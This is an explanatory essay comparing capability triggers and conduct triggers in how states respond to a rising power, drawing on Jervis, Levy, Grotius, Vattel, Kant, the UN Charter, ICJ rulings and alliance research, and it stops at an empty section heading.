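# Capability triggers and conduct triggers in international responses to powerful states

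## What is the difference between a capability trigger and a conduct trigger?

Governments that want to restrain a powerful state can act on what that state has become able to do, or wait until it does something wrong. The same choice arises in the law on the use of force, alliance treaties, arms control and recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who drafted them have made different choices.

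Suppose an imaginary state, Norland, doubles its military power in five years without attacking or threatening anyone or breaking a treaty. If its neighbours have agreed to act once its forces have grown by half, they will have to act in just under three years, since doubling in five years means growing by about 15 per cent a year. Their agreed response might be anything from buying more aircraft to bombing shipyards, and Norland's clean record makes no difference. If they have instead agreed to act only when Norland invades someone, the agreement requires nothing of them during those five years. They avoid a needless quarrel if Norland never invades, but if it invades in the sixth year, they face an army at least twice the size of the one they could have opposed at the beginning.

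A capability trigger is a rule or policy under which others respond once a state's overall power or a particular ability passes a certain level, whatever the state has done. Under a conduct trigger, others respond once a state commits a specified act, such as an invasion. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a military response when they cross an important threshold, the clearest being the nuclear one. His examples include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

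### Capability, intention and conduct

Capability is what a state could do with its forces and resources. Conduct is what it has done. Intention is what its leaders mean to do. Norland's neighbours would most like to know its intentions, because a Norland with no interest in conquest is much less dangerous, whatever the size of its army. But nobody can measure intentions, and they change. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, so even a correct reading of Norland's present government is weak evidence about the government it will have in ten years.

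Observers therefore infer intention from capability, with mixed results. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the Americans would allow only 60. Japan's spokesman took this as a sign that they wished to keep the option of attack. Jervis, who reports both exchanges, warns that such inferences often go wrong because governments underestimate how far their own forces menace others. Chamberlain was right about Germany, but his argument had the same form as the Japanese one, so the form alone cannot show whether such an inference is sound.

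### Balance of power, collective security and the security dilemma

The capability trigger corresponds to the older doctrine of the balance of power, and the conduct trigger to that of collective security. "Balance of power" means both a distribution of power in which no state can dominate the rest and the policy of maintaining it. Governments that follow the policy would oppose Norland because of its size. Collective security is an arrangement in which all members undertake to oppose any member that commits aggression, so they would leave Norland alone unless it attacked. In his speech to the US Senate, *A World League for Peace*, Woodrow Wilson (1917) contrasted the two doctrines by calling for "a community of power" instead of a balance.

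Collective security depends on its members' confidence that it will work. Jervis observes that a government with this confidence can be relaxed about a neighbour's arms, and that with complete faith in the system no state would want an army at all. But members cannot fully test the promise of help until one of them is invaded, and a government that doubts the promise will go back to watching its neighbours' strength.

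Watching and arming have a drawback, which Jervis calls the security dilemma: much of what a government does to make its own country safer leaves other countries less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct, because the British fleet could threaten German trade and colonies in any quarrel. Similarly, if Norland's neighbours arm in response to its growth, they may give it a reason to grow further, even if every government involved would have preferred to leave things alone.

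Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need for an attack. Where they do differ, peaceful states can recognise each other, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives its neighbours early warning. Often the two kinds of weapon do not differ much. Tanks led the German breakthrough of 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Anti-aircraft weapons look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Fortifications and fixed guns are easier to classify as defensive, since they cannot occupy another state's territory. A capability trigger that names particular weapons will work better the more clearly those weapons are offensive.

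Vulnerability also matters, and Jervis's evidence on it bears most directly on the choice of trigger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to make its intentions clear and then stop it. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. British leaders accordingly rejected the right to interfere in other states' internal affairs that Austria's chancellor, Metternich, claimed. Britain could safely rely on a conduct trigger, but that does not mean Austria was wrong to want an earlier one.

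A conduct trigger does not remove the dilemma either. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed "solely at armed aggression", and Senator Tom Connally likened it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis cites the exchange as a failure of empathy. A state with no plans to attack may still fear the forces backing such a treaty, because those forces are themselves a capability.

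### Preventive and pre-emptive war

Preventive war is the most extreme response to a capability trigger. A state starts one to stop another from becoming stronger, even though no attack is imminent, whereas it starts a pre-emptive war because its leaders believe that an enemy is about to attack. Levy describes the preventive logic as "better now than later" and holds that the primary issue is power, with specific disputes secondary. The Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* attributes the motive to fear of the future, in which a war five years from now would be worse than a war today.

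Writers disagree about how firm the line between the two is. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray says that officials and analysts have confused pre-emption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is controversial. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the US Defense Department, argues that academics also have trouble drawing the line and that much of the distinction expresses a moral preference. This is partly right, since imminence comes in degrees, but the two require different evidence. A government that claims to pre-empt has to point to a particular attack in preparation, and preparations such as massing troops on a border are a kind of conduct. Preventive action requires only a projection of the other side's growth.

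Governments seem to know that responding to conduct sounds more justified than responding to capability. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Their motive was Russia's capability, but they planned to justify the war publicly by Russia's conduct. A state can therefore abuse a conduct trigger if it can provoke the act it is waiting for.

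### Mixed cases

Three kinds of rule do not fall neatly on either side.

An agreed limit is a cap on capability that a state has accepted by treaty, so exceeding it is also a wrongful act. Jervis recounts that under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese battleship beyond that ratio would have worried American planners before the signing, but afterwards it would also have broken the treaty. Other parties could then object to what Japan had done without having to argue that Japan was too strong. This advantage covers only what the treaty limits, and until 1930 Japan could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. An agreed limit also needs the consent of the state it restrains, and Jervis notes that treaties limiting offensive weapons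 have been rare.

A rule may also depend on an object's purpose, permitting it for one use and forbidding it for another. Observers then have to judge intention from design, quantity or location. Before the United States entered the First World War, Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the stern, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. Railways and ports raise the same question, since a railway with no commercial value suggests a military motive. The purpose of most weapons is less clear than that of a stern gun, so a trigger based on purpose brings back much of the uncertainty about intention.

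Finally, building a weapon is itself an act, so if Norland's neighbours respond to the launch of a new missile submarine, it can be unclear whether they are responding to capability or to conduct. One test is whether they would respond if Norland reached the same position without the act. Power is relative, so Norland could come to dominate the region without building anything if everyone else grew weaker. A rule that would apply even then is a capability trigger, while a rule that applies only to building, testing or buying the weapon has a conduct element. How much that element matters depends on whether Norland had a duty to refrain. Without such a duty, calling the construction "conduct" adds little to the complaint that Norland is getting stronger.

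### The ladder of responses

Either kind of trigger determines when other states act, but not how. Their mildest option is to build up their own forces. Stronger options, in increasing order, are forming an alliance, refusing to export technology to the powerful state, imposing broader trade or financial sanctions, sabotage, and war. Levy counts arming, alliances and covert action among the alternatives to preventive war and notes that they share its aim of forestalling a decline in relative power. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine explains that preventive war is tempting because it offers the hope of removing the danger, whereas a state that only balances against the danger has to live with it.

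Higher rungs need a stronger justification because they do more harm to a state that may turn out to have been harmless, and because the harm is harder to undo. A government can let an alliance lapse or issue an export licence after all. It cannot reverse a bombing. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that Norland will commit aggression if left alone, *L* the loss that the aggression would cause, *q* the chance that the response prevents it, and *C* the cost of the response to everyone, which falls due whether or not the suspicion was correct. The response is worthwhile only if

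*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*q* × *L*).

Suppose extra arms cost 1 per cent of the loss from aggression and work half the time. A 2 per cent chance of aggression is then enough to justify them. If a war costs 40 per cent of the loss and also works half the time, the neighbours need to be more than 80 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 2 and 80 per cent shows why a reason that justifies an alliance may not justify an attack. Norland's growth alone could easily support a 2 per cent estimate but will seldom support one above 80 per cent. An actual invasion brings *p* close to certainty. Levy's work is also relevant to *q*, because the benefit of a strike may be too temporary to be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

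Advocates of early action can answer that *L* is sometimes enormous, which lowers the required probability. A high-level panel of the United Nations (2004), in *A More Secure World*, presented this argument fairly, using the example of terrorists who hold a nuclear weapon. But it objected to letting each government make the calculation for itself: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel wanted any state with good evidence for preventive force to take the case to the Security Council, which could authorise it. If the Council refused, the panel argued, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. But the opportunity to prevent an attack may close years before the attack would come, for instance because a facility is about to move underground.

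The panel also proposed five criteria for military force: seriousness of threat, proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and balance of consequences. Last resort and proportional means together in effect call for gradual escalation. But the ranking of measures from mild to severe is only approximate, because broad sanctions can hurt more people than a well-aimed act of sabotage. The panel urged the Council to keep working to reduce the humanitarian consequences of sanctions.

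### Comparing the triggers

| | Capability trigger | Conduct trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What others observe | Forces, resources or a specified ability | A specified act, and who committed it |
| When action comes | Before any attack, once the state passes the level | After the act, or while it is under way |
| Typical error | Action against a state that would have stayed peaceful | Action too late to stop or reverse the harm |
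| Incentive for the powerful state | Stay below the level, hide growth, or rush past it | Avoid the specified act, stay just short of it, or wait until too strong to stop |

The triggers can be compared in particular cases using five tests. Timeliness is whether other states act while action can still succeed, and the contrast between Britain and Austria suggests that this depends on which state is waiting. Error includes both acting needlessly and missing a real danger, each weighted by the harm it does, so the same rate of false alarms may be acceptable when the response is an alliance but not when it is a bombing campaign.

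Both kinds of trigger need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state has crossed a limit or broken a rule. A conduct trigger also needs attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act. Jervis writes that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later, although it would relieve immediate worries and give some warning.

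A trigger is legitimate if other states accept it as a ground for action. The United Nations panel tied legitimacy to solid evidence and right reasons, and rivals will find it hard to show right reasons for a capability level they chose for Norland without its agreement. The last test is how the trigger affects incentives. If the neighbours set the level below what Norland needs to defend itself, Norland has no acceptable way to comply and a strong reason to conceal what it builds. A conduct trigger gives Norland a reason to keep the peace now, but leaves it free to build enough strength to ignore the trigger later.

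## Has growing strength ever been a lawful ground for action?

A state may lawfully respond to a neighbour's growing strength by arming itself or finding allies. Earlier jurists agreed on this but disputed whether growth could also justify war, and two prominent early writers came close to saying it could. Modern rules do not allow such a war, although the UN Security Council can treat a dangerous capability as a ground for action.

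### War from just fear

Sixteenth-century Spanish theologians, working in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, held that a ruler could justly begin a war only in response to an injury. Francisco de Vitoria, the best known of them, accepted only harm already inflicted as a just cause. Under this strict conduct trigger, a neighbour's growing strength alone did not justify war.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford while England was at war with Spain, argued in *De iure belli* (1598) that a state may act before it is attacked when that is safer, because if it waits to avenge an injury it may not survive it. He made this argument in a chapter on defence "on grounds of expediency". He did not think anyone could say in general what a ruler may fear, and he considered the private-law definitions of justified fear unsuitable for public affairs. But he thought states should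 always oppose powerful and ambitious princes, because no gain satisfies them and they never lack a pretext for war. He applied this maxim to the Ottoman Turks and to Spain, and called for joint action before either took up arms. His model was Lorenzo de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, who he believed had given Italy peace by keeping its states in balance.

But if each ruler judges his own fears, the feared state may do the same. Spain could cite the coalition Gentili wanted as grounds for attacking England first. Gentili could accept this because he held that a war can be just on both sides. He reasoned that people seldom know who is in the right, so a plausible claim is enough for each side. His position is consistent, but a rule that puts both sides in the right does not help other states decide which to support. His maxim is also not a pure capability trigger, since it applies to princes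 who are ambitious as well as powerful.

In his essay *Of Empire*, the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon gave kings one general rule about neighbours, which was to keep watch that none "overgrow" through territory, trade or other means and so become better able to harm them. He admired the period when Henry VIII of England, Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V watched one another so closely that none could gain "a palm of ground" without the other two restoring the balance, by alliance or if necessary by war. They would not "take up peace at interest", meaning that they would not accept peace now if it led to greater danger later. Bacon maintained, against the theologians, that "a just fear of an imminent danger" was a lawful cause of war even if nobody had struck a blow.

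Bacon's argument conflates pre-emptive and preventive war. Fear of an imminent attack supports pre-emptive war, while a war to take back a rival's small territorial gain is preventive. He also used the broader argument in 1624, when he gave just fear as one of the reasons for a preventive war against Spain (Vagts and Vagts, 1979, *The Balance of Power in International Law*). His example of Francis and Charles is less encouraging than he made it sound. Their watchfulness may have prevented either from dominating Europe, but they still fought each other repeatedly.

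### Power and proof of intention

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius attacked Gentili's position in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he granted that a neighbour's growing strength might make a war expedient but denied that it could make one just. He wrote that no one can have complete security and that the proper protection against uncertain fears is divine providence and "defensive precaution".

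Grotius took his standard from private self-defence, where the danger must be immediate. If an assailant seizes a weapon, apparently intending to kill, the victim may strike first. But someone who discovers a plot to poison him may not kill the plotter, because he may now be able to prevent the poisoning and can be expected to go to the law. In a later chapter, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius applied similar reasoning to states. A neighbour that builds a fortress on its own land gives no cause for war unless a treaty prohibits it, and the right response is to build defences too. A defensive war requires moral certainty that the neighbour has "not only Forces sufficient, but a full Intention to injure us", in the translation in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*.

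The comparison with private life is the weak point, because the target of a poisoner can go to a magistrate, whereas Grotius himself observed that public war takes place only where judicial remedies cease to exist. He made some allowance for this by accepting that suspicion of hostile intentions could justify "armed prevention" short of war, and that sovereigns could punish wrongs as well as repel them, which gave them some power to prevent more distant aggression. Even so, a fortress may be useless against a rival that will soon be overwhelmingly strong, and a state may not be morally certain of that rival's intentions until the rival invades. In terms of the earlier calculation, Grotius required *p*, the probability of aggression, to be close to one however large the loss *L* might be, which protects a harmless rising state very well but puts its neighbours at some risk.

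The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel tried to reduce that risk in *The Law of Nations* (1758) by letting the standard of proof vary with the stakes. Vattel wrote that the right to ward off a danger is in a "compound ratio" of its probability and the greatness of the evil. This is *p* × *L*, which leaves out the burden of responding and the chance that the response will succeed. If a state may act on a 50 per cent chance of losing a province, it may act on a 5 per cent chance of a loss ten times as great. On its own, the ratio would allow war on very weak evidence if the feared disaster were large enough, so Vattel's other requirements matter a good deal.

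Vattel required a sign of bad intent. He held that a state wrongs nobody if it grows through good government or its ruler lawfully inherits a province, because "power alone does not threaten an injury". He admitted that one could almost always suppose a will to oppress in a state able to do so with impunity, but concluded only that neighbours could act on the first signs of it, such as proofs of injustice, greed or ambition. If a suspect state was about to make a formidable gain, they could demand guarantees of its good behaviour and use force if it hesitated. If a neighbour was arming in peacetime, they should first ask why. If it had never acted treacherously and had no current dispute with them, they should accept its word and take precautions.

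Vattel's main example was the Spanish succession. Charles II of Spain, who died in 1700, left his crown to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Vattel argued that if Charles had left it to Louis himself, the other powers could have opposed the union by force. Spain and France could each defend themselves alone, so a union would presumably have been for domination, and Louis had already shown his ambition. Vattel compared the danger to a stranger aiming a musket at a traveller, who need not wait for the shot. But several powers went to war to keep even Anjou off the throne. Anjou kept it, and Vattel concluded that "their policy was too suspicious". By his account, the powers overreacted even though both of his conditions were met, a record of ambition and the prospect of a large gain.

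Vattel also gave the neighbours an easier ground for action. Once a formidable state does "the least injustice" to anyone, all nations may join the victim and reduce the offender's power. Under this rule, other states watch a state because of its capability but may not act until it commits an offence. Vattel expected this to be enough in practice, because he thought that perhaps no state had ever grown remarkably without giving others just cause for complaint. If that is true, however, a coalition that fears a rising state need only wait for a minor offence and can then impose a penalty that reflects the state's size rather than what it did.

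Vattel treated a powerful state that behaves correctly as a separate case. Its neighbours could form a confederacy against it and give one another trade advantages that they denied it. Such measures were always lawful, since every state may grant favours as it likes.

### Kant on announcing the rule

Immanuel Kant gave two answers within a few years. One, in section 56 of his *Doctrine of Right*, was that a state that menacingly increases its power by acquiring territory wrongs its weaker neighbours even before it does anything to them. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains that, for Kant, an increase in relative power triggers a "right of anticipatory attack" in the state of nature, where there is no common legal authority. The reasoning is that a weak state with no court or police to protect its rights keeps them only as long as its strong neighbour chooses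 to respect them.

In an earlier essay, *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had described standing armies as a continuing threat to other states. They encourage an arms race that eventually makes peace a heavier burden than a short war. But in an appendix he denied that weaker states had a right to attack a neighbour for becoming formidable. His test was whether a state could announce its rule without defeating the rule's purpose. If Norland's neighbours declared that they would attack any state that grew too strong, Norland would have every reason to attack first, while they were still divided, and the announcement would bring on the war they feared.

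This is a serious objection to any published capability trigger that leads to war. It is much weaker if the announced response is an alliance, which gives Norland little reason to risk a war, or if Norland is not yet strong enough to win by striking first.

The two answers are easier to reconcile if section 56 is read as describing lawless conditions, which Kant thought states had a duty to leave. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* emphasises that he wanted peace to rest on a universal legal order rather than a balance of power. Elsewhere Kant compared a peace based on balance to a house in a story by Swift, so perfectly balanced that it fell when a sparrow landed on it. Section 56 therefore gives little support for attacking a growing rival while a working legal order exists, though how well the present order works is open to argument.

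### Balance as a treaty term

The treaties signed at Utrecht in 1713 ended most of the fighting over the Spanish succession. Anjou remained king of Spain as Philip V but renounced his claim to the French throne, and the French princes next in line renounced their claims to the Spanish throne. Vagts and Vagts list repeated references to balance and equilibrium in these renunciations.

Utrecht dealt with the fear that the French and Spanish crowns would be united with specific promises, which anyone who tried to unite them would be breaking. It did not create a general right to attack a state that had grown too strong. France also promised to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk, from which privateers had raided English shipping. On Grotius's account, a foreign fortress was no cause for war unless a treaty prohibited it, and a treaty now prohibited this one.

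According to Vagts and Vagts, one British statute mentioned the balance of power from 1726 until 1867, but jurists were less sure that the idea belonged to the law. The American Henry Wheaton assigned such questions to "the science of politics". Lassa Oppenheim, whose textbook was widely used in the early twentieth century, thought that international law could not exist without a balance, because without a central authority only the power of other states could restrain a lawbreaker. Yet he too classed the balance as a principle of politics, and later editions of his book dropped the comment. His position is coherent, because even if law may work better when no state can ignore the rest, that does not give any state a legal right to fight for that condition.

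### Force under the UN Charter

Suppose Norland has doubled its power without attacking anyone, and its neighbours want to bomb its shipyards. Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has required members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Bombing the shipyards would plainly be a use of force, but building ships there would not. The shipbuilding could become part of an unlawful threat if Norland used the fleet to back a demand for territory, since the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. To bomb the shipyards lawfully, the neighbours would need an exception to Article 2(4), and the Charter has two main ones, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council.

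Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers take these words literally and conclude that no state may use force until an attack has begun. Others, including the British and American governments, argue that the older customary right survived and covers an imminent attack.

International lawyers discussing anticipatory self-defence usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 a British party crossed the Niagara River at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force must not be excessive.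 The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle but argued that the facts satisfied it. The Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's words when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

The *Caroline* formula is stricter than its frequent use in arguments for early action might suggest. It applies only when an attack is coming, and limits how soon a government may respond. Norland's neighbours do not meet it, because they have years to deliberate and several means to choose from. The ICJ has not settled whether an imminent attack is enough to justify force. It left the point open in 1986 because neither side had raised it. In 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits laid down there. Whether or not Article 51 permits force against an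 imminent attack, it does not permit force against a state merely because that state is growing stronger.

The General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression also rests on conduct. It defines aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another in breach of the UN Charter. The listed examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade, and sending armed bands to carry out attacks of comparable gravity. Acquiring weapons is not among them, though the Security Council may add to the list. Under Article 5, no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression, so fear of a rival's growth would not excuse it. The definition is not binding in itself, although the International Court of Justice has treated part of it as customary law.

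The ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* contains the most direct statement on growing strength. The United States had trained and armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and had mined its harbours. It argued, among other things, that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. Chamberlain had inferred Germany's intent from its arms in the same way in 1939. In paragraph 269 the Court refused to examine the American claim, holding that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to all states.

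In paragraph 269, the Court was deciding whether armaments could help to excuse military action that would otherwise be unlawful. The paragraph does not mean that large forces are harmless or that other states must ignore them. Its exception for rules a state has accepted preserves agreed limits, just as Grotius made an exception for a fortress that a treaty prohibited.

### Responses short of force

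Norland's neighbours may still enlarge their own forces, form an alliance, expel Norland's diplomats, end voluntary aid or refuse to sell it advanced machinery. Lawyers call an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation "retorsion". Because retorsion requires no prior wrong, a capability trigger is a lawful basis for it. Vattel said something similar about confederacies and trade preferences.

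States are less free to cut off trade than they were in Vattel's time, because most have made promises about it. The United States stopped trade with Nicaragua in 1985, and in the *Nicaragua* case the Court found that this did not breach the customary rule against intervention, since a state need not go on trading with another unless it has a specific obligation to do so. But the Court also found that the embargo breached a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries.

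Members of the World Trade Organization face a similar constraint. They may invoke an exception for essential security interests, for example over trade in arms or during an emergency in international relations. But in a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A government that fears Norland's growth would therefore do better to identify a specific military use for the goods it withholds than to cite Norland's size.

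The neighbours may want to do something they have promised not to do, such as suspending landing rights that a treaty guarantees to Norland's airlines. That can be lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's breach of the law. The main statement of the rules is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The injured state must normally call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury, aim to bring the offender back into compliance, and end when it complies. A state that wrongly believes it has been injured acts at its own risk.

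If Norland has merely bought ten submarines, its neighbours have no right to a countermeasure. If a treaty limited it to eight, the two extra boats would be a breach, and the neighbours could suspend the landing rights until Norland gave them up. If the breach were serious enough, they could also suspend the treaty and build more submarines of their own.

A breach of an agreed limit permits countermeasures but not force, unless the Security Council authorizes force or Norland attacks. Sabotage is also unlawful in most cases. Agents who wreck a shipyard in Norland violate its sovereignty, so their government cannot call this retorsion, and if the damage is severe enough, the act counts as a use of force. Milder interference might qualify as a countermeasure, but only if Norland had broken the law first.

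### Capability before the Security Council

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat to the peace need not involve any violation of law. Once the Council has found a threat, it may impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. The Charter thus allows for capability triggers, but gives the decision to a collective body.

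In 1977, the UN Security Council determined in Resolution 418 that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to international peace and imposed a mandatory arms embargo. The threat it named was a capability, although it referred to the apartheid government's policies and acts in explaining why. In the more general Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to peace. It required every state to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring such weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports.

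Resolution 1540 is the clearer example of a capability trigger because its duties applied even if no terrorist group had been caught with a weapon. Critics objected that fifteen governments were legislating for the whole world without the consent a treaty requires. The resolution is narrower than its statement about proliferation might suggest. Its main duties concern non-state groups, and it does not change rights or obligations under the existing weapons treaties. It does not permit any state to attack another over its arsenal or require the recognised nuclear powers to disarm.

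The Council also could not easily impose such a requirement. Its substantive decisions need nine votes out of fifteen and fail if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is voting on enforcement measures. The five are also the only nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Any of them can block a finding that its own strength threatens peace, and can protect an ally in the same way, so the Council cannot enforce a capability trigger against the states with the greatest capabilities. One defence of the veto is that without it the Council might order action against a nuclear power and start the kind of war it exists to prevent.

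The veto can block responses to conduct too, as when Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. But an invaded state does not need the Council's permission to defend itself, and other states may fight alongside it in collective self-defence if it asks them to. Growing strength gives other states no such right, so if a veto blocks the Council, they have no legal basis for using force against a state that has merely grown stronger.

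When a veto prevents the Security Council from acting, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution. However, it can recommend armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not a threat to the peace.

### The American doctrine of 2002 and its critics

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the George W. Bush administration argued in its *National Security Strategy* that these rules allowed action too late. The older law of anticipatory self-defence assumed visible preparations, such as the massing of armies and fleets, but terrorists and what the administration called rogue states could conceal weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. The administration therefore proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to the capabilities and objectives of such enemies. It argued that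 a greater threat made a stronger case for acting in advance, even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain.

This is close to Vattel's ratio, in which a larger possible loss lowers the required probability. The administration described rogue states partly by their conduct, including contempt for international law and support for terrorism, and did not propose to attack states simply for being strong. It also warned other governments not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. In a separate passage, it declared that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade rivals from trying to equal or surpass them. That policy also responds to capability, but it relies on arming, which is lawful.

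The Bush administration rightly pointed out that a small group with a nuclear device might give no sign that satisfied Webster's formula until it was too late. Critics replied that the administration had changed the meaning of imminence without showing that the law had changed. It called action against dangers that were still emerging "pre-emption", though this is ordinarily defined as prevention. Although Britain had joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament the next year that the law allows force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat.

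Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, warned in 2003 that the American reasoning could set a precedent for other states to use force lawlessly. The high-level panel he appointed accepted action against an imminent attack but wanted earlier action to go through the Security Council. Member states reaffirmed at their 2005 summit that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats. The veto remains a difficulty, but letting every government decide for itself would have the same defect as Gentili's rule. Iran or North Korea could cite American capabilities and talk of regime change as grounds for striking first.

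Some lawyers have since sought a middle position. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups. He would judge imminence by the probability and likely scale of an attack, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, and whether the defender will probably have another chance to prevent it with less harm. This would let a government act days or weeks earlier than Webster's formula allows if the last good opportunity is about to pass. But the government would still have to identify an attack that somebody is preparing. Norland's neighbours could not do so, because their only evidence is a growth rate.

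## Have states combined against the strongest state or the most aggressive one?

States may lawfully ally against a neighbour solely because it is getting stronger, but they have done so less readily than balance-of-power theory suggests. The great powers of Europe tended to combine against a state whose army came close to dominating the continent, but most joined only after that state had attacked or threatened someone. The leading naval powers met much less opposition.

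### Opposing power or opposing threat

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern version of the balance-of-power argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival. It can build up its own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or find allies, which he called external balancing. It should prefer allies on the weaker side, even if the stronger side has behaved well, because the stronger side could dominate it. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) quotes a later remark by Waltz that an "excessive accumulation of power" by one state or coalition leads others to oppose it.

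Stephen Walt argued in a 1985 article and in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threat rather than power alone. He divided threat into aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived aggressive intentions. During the Cold War, Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Walt tested his idea on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states there balanced against threatening states much more often than they sided with them, and that they usually balanced against a neighbour rather than a superpower.

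Walt's theory favours conduct over capability less than it may appear to, because three of its four factors concern what a state has or where it is. If Norland had a large tank army on its neighbours' border, it would score highly on all three even if it had never behaved aggressively. The fourth factor, perceived intentions, is broader than conduct because leaders also infer intentions from ideology and arms. This factor is also hard to test fairly, because a scholar who already knows which states allied against Germany will easily find officials who called Germany aggressive.

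Schweller's own argument poses a problem for both theories. He holds that states often "bandwagon", or join the stronger side, because they expect a share of the gains. Italy did this in June 1940, when it declared war on France after Germany had all but won.

### Five centuries of European alliances

In 2005, Levy and another political scientist, William Thompson, tested the balancing prediction on the European great powers since 1495. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises their finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony, meaning dominance over all the rest, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that. Having the strongest army was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition.

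*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares Europe with the global maritime system over five centuries, looking at how concentrated power was and at the number and size of alliances for and against the leading state. In Europe, coalitions often formed against a would-be hegemon. At sea, coalitions against the leading state were fewer and smaller the more naval power it held, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

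Levy and Thompson's explanation is that armies can seize territory and depose governments, whereas navies mostly protect trade. A dominant sea power may impose poor terms on other countries' merchants, but this matters less to a great power than invasion. The sea power may also be a useful ally against a threatening neighbour, or organise a trading system from which others profit. They quote Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that German militarism encroached on social and political freedom while British "marinism" did not.

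That account fits the great powers better than it fits everyone else. Britain's navy did not conquer France or Russia, but it helped Britain to take India and to force opium on China. The test also does little to separate strength from conduct. France under Louis XIV and Napoleon came close to hegemony and also fought wars of expansion, so a correlation between strength and opposition does not show whether opponents were reacting to France's strength or its aggression. Levy has pointed out elsewhere that a strong state may decide not to expand because it expects to face a coalition, in which case no coalition forms. A count of alliances would miss such cases, although balancing would have worked in them.

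### Older and non-European systems

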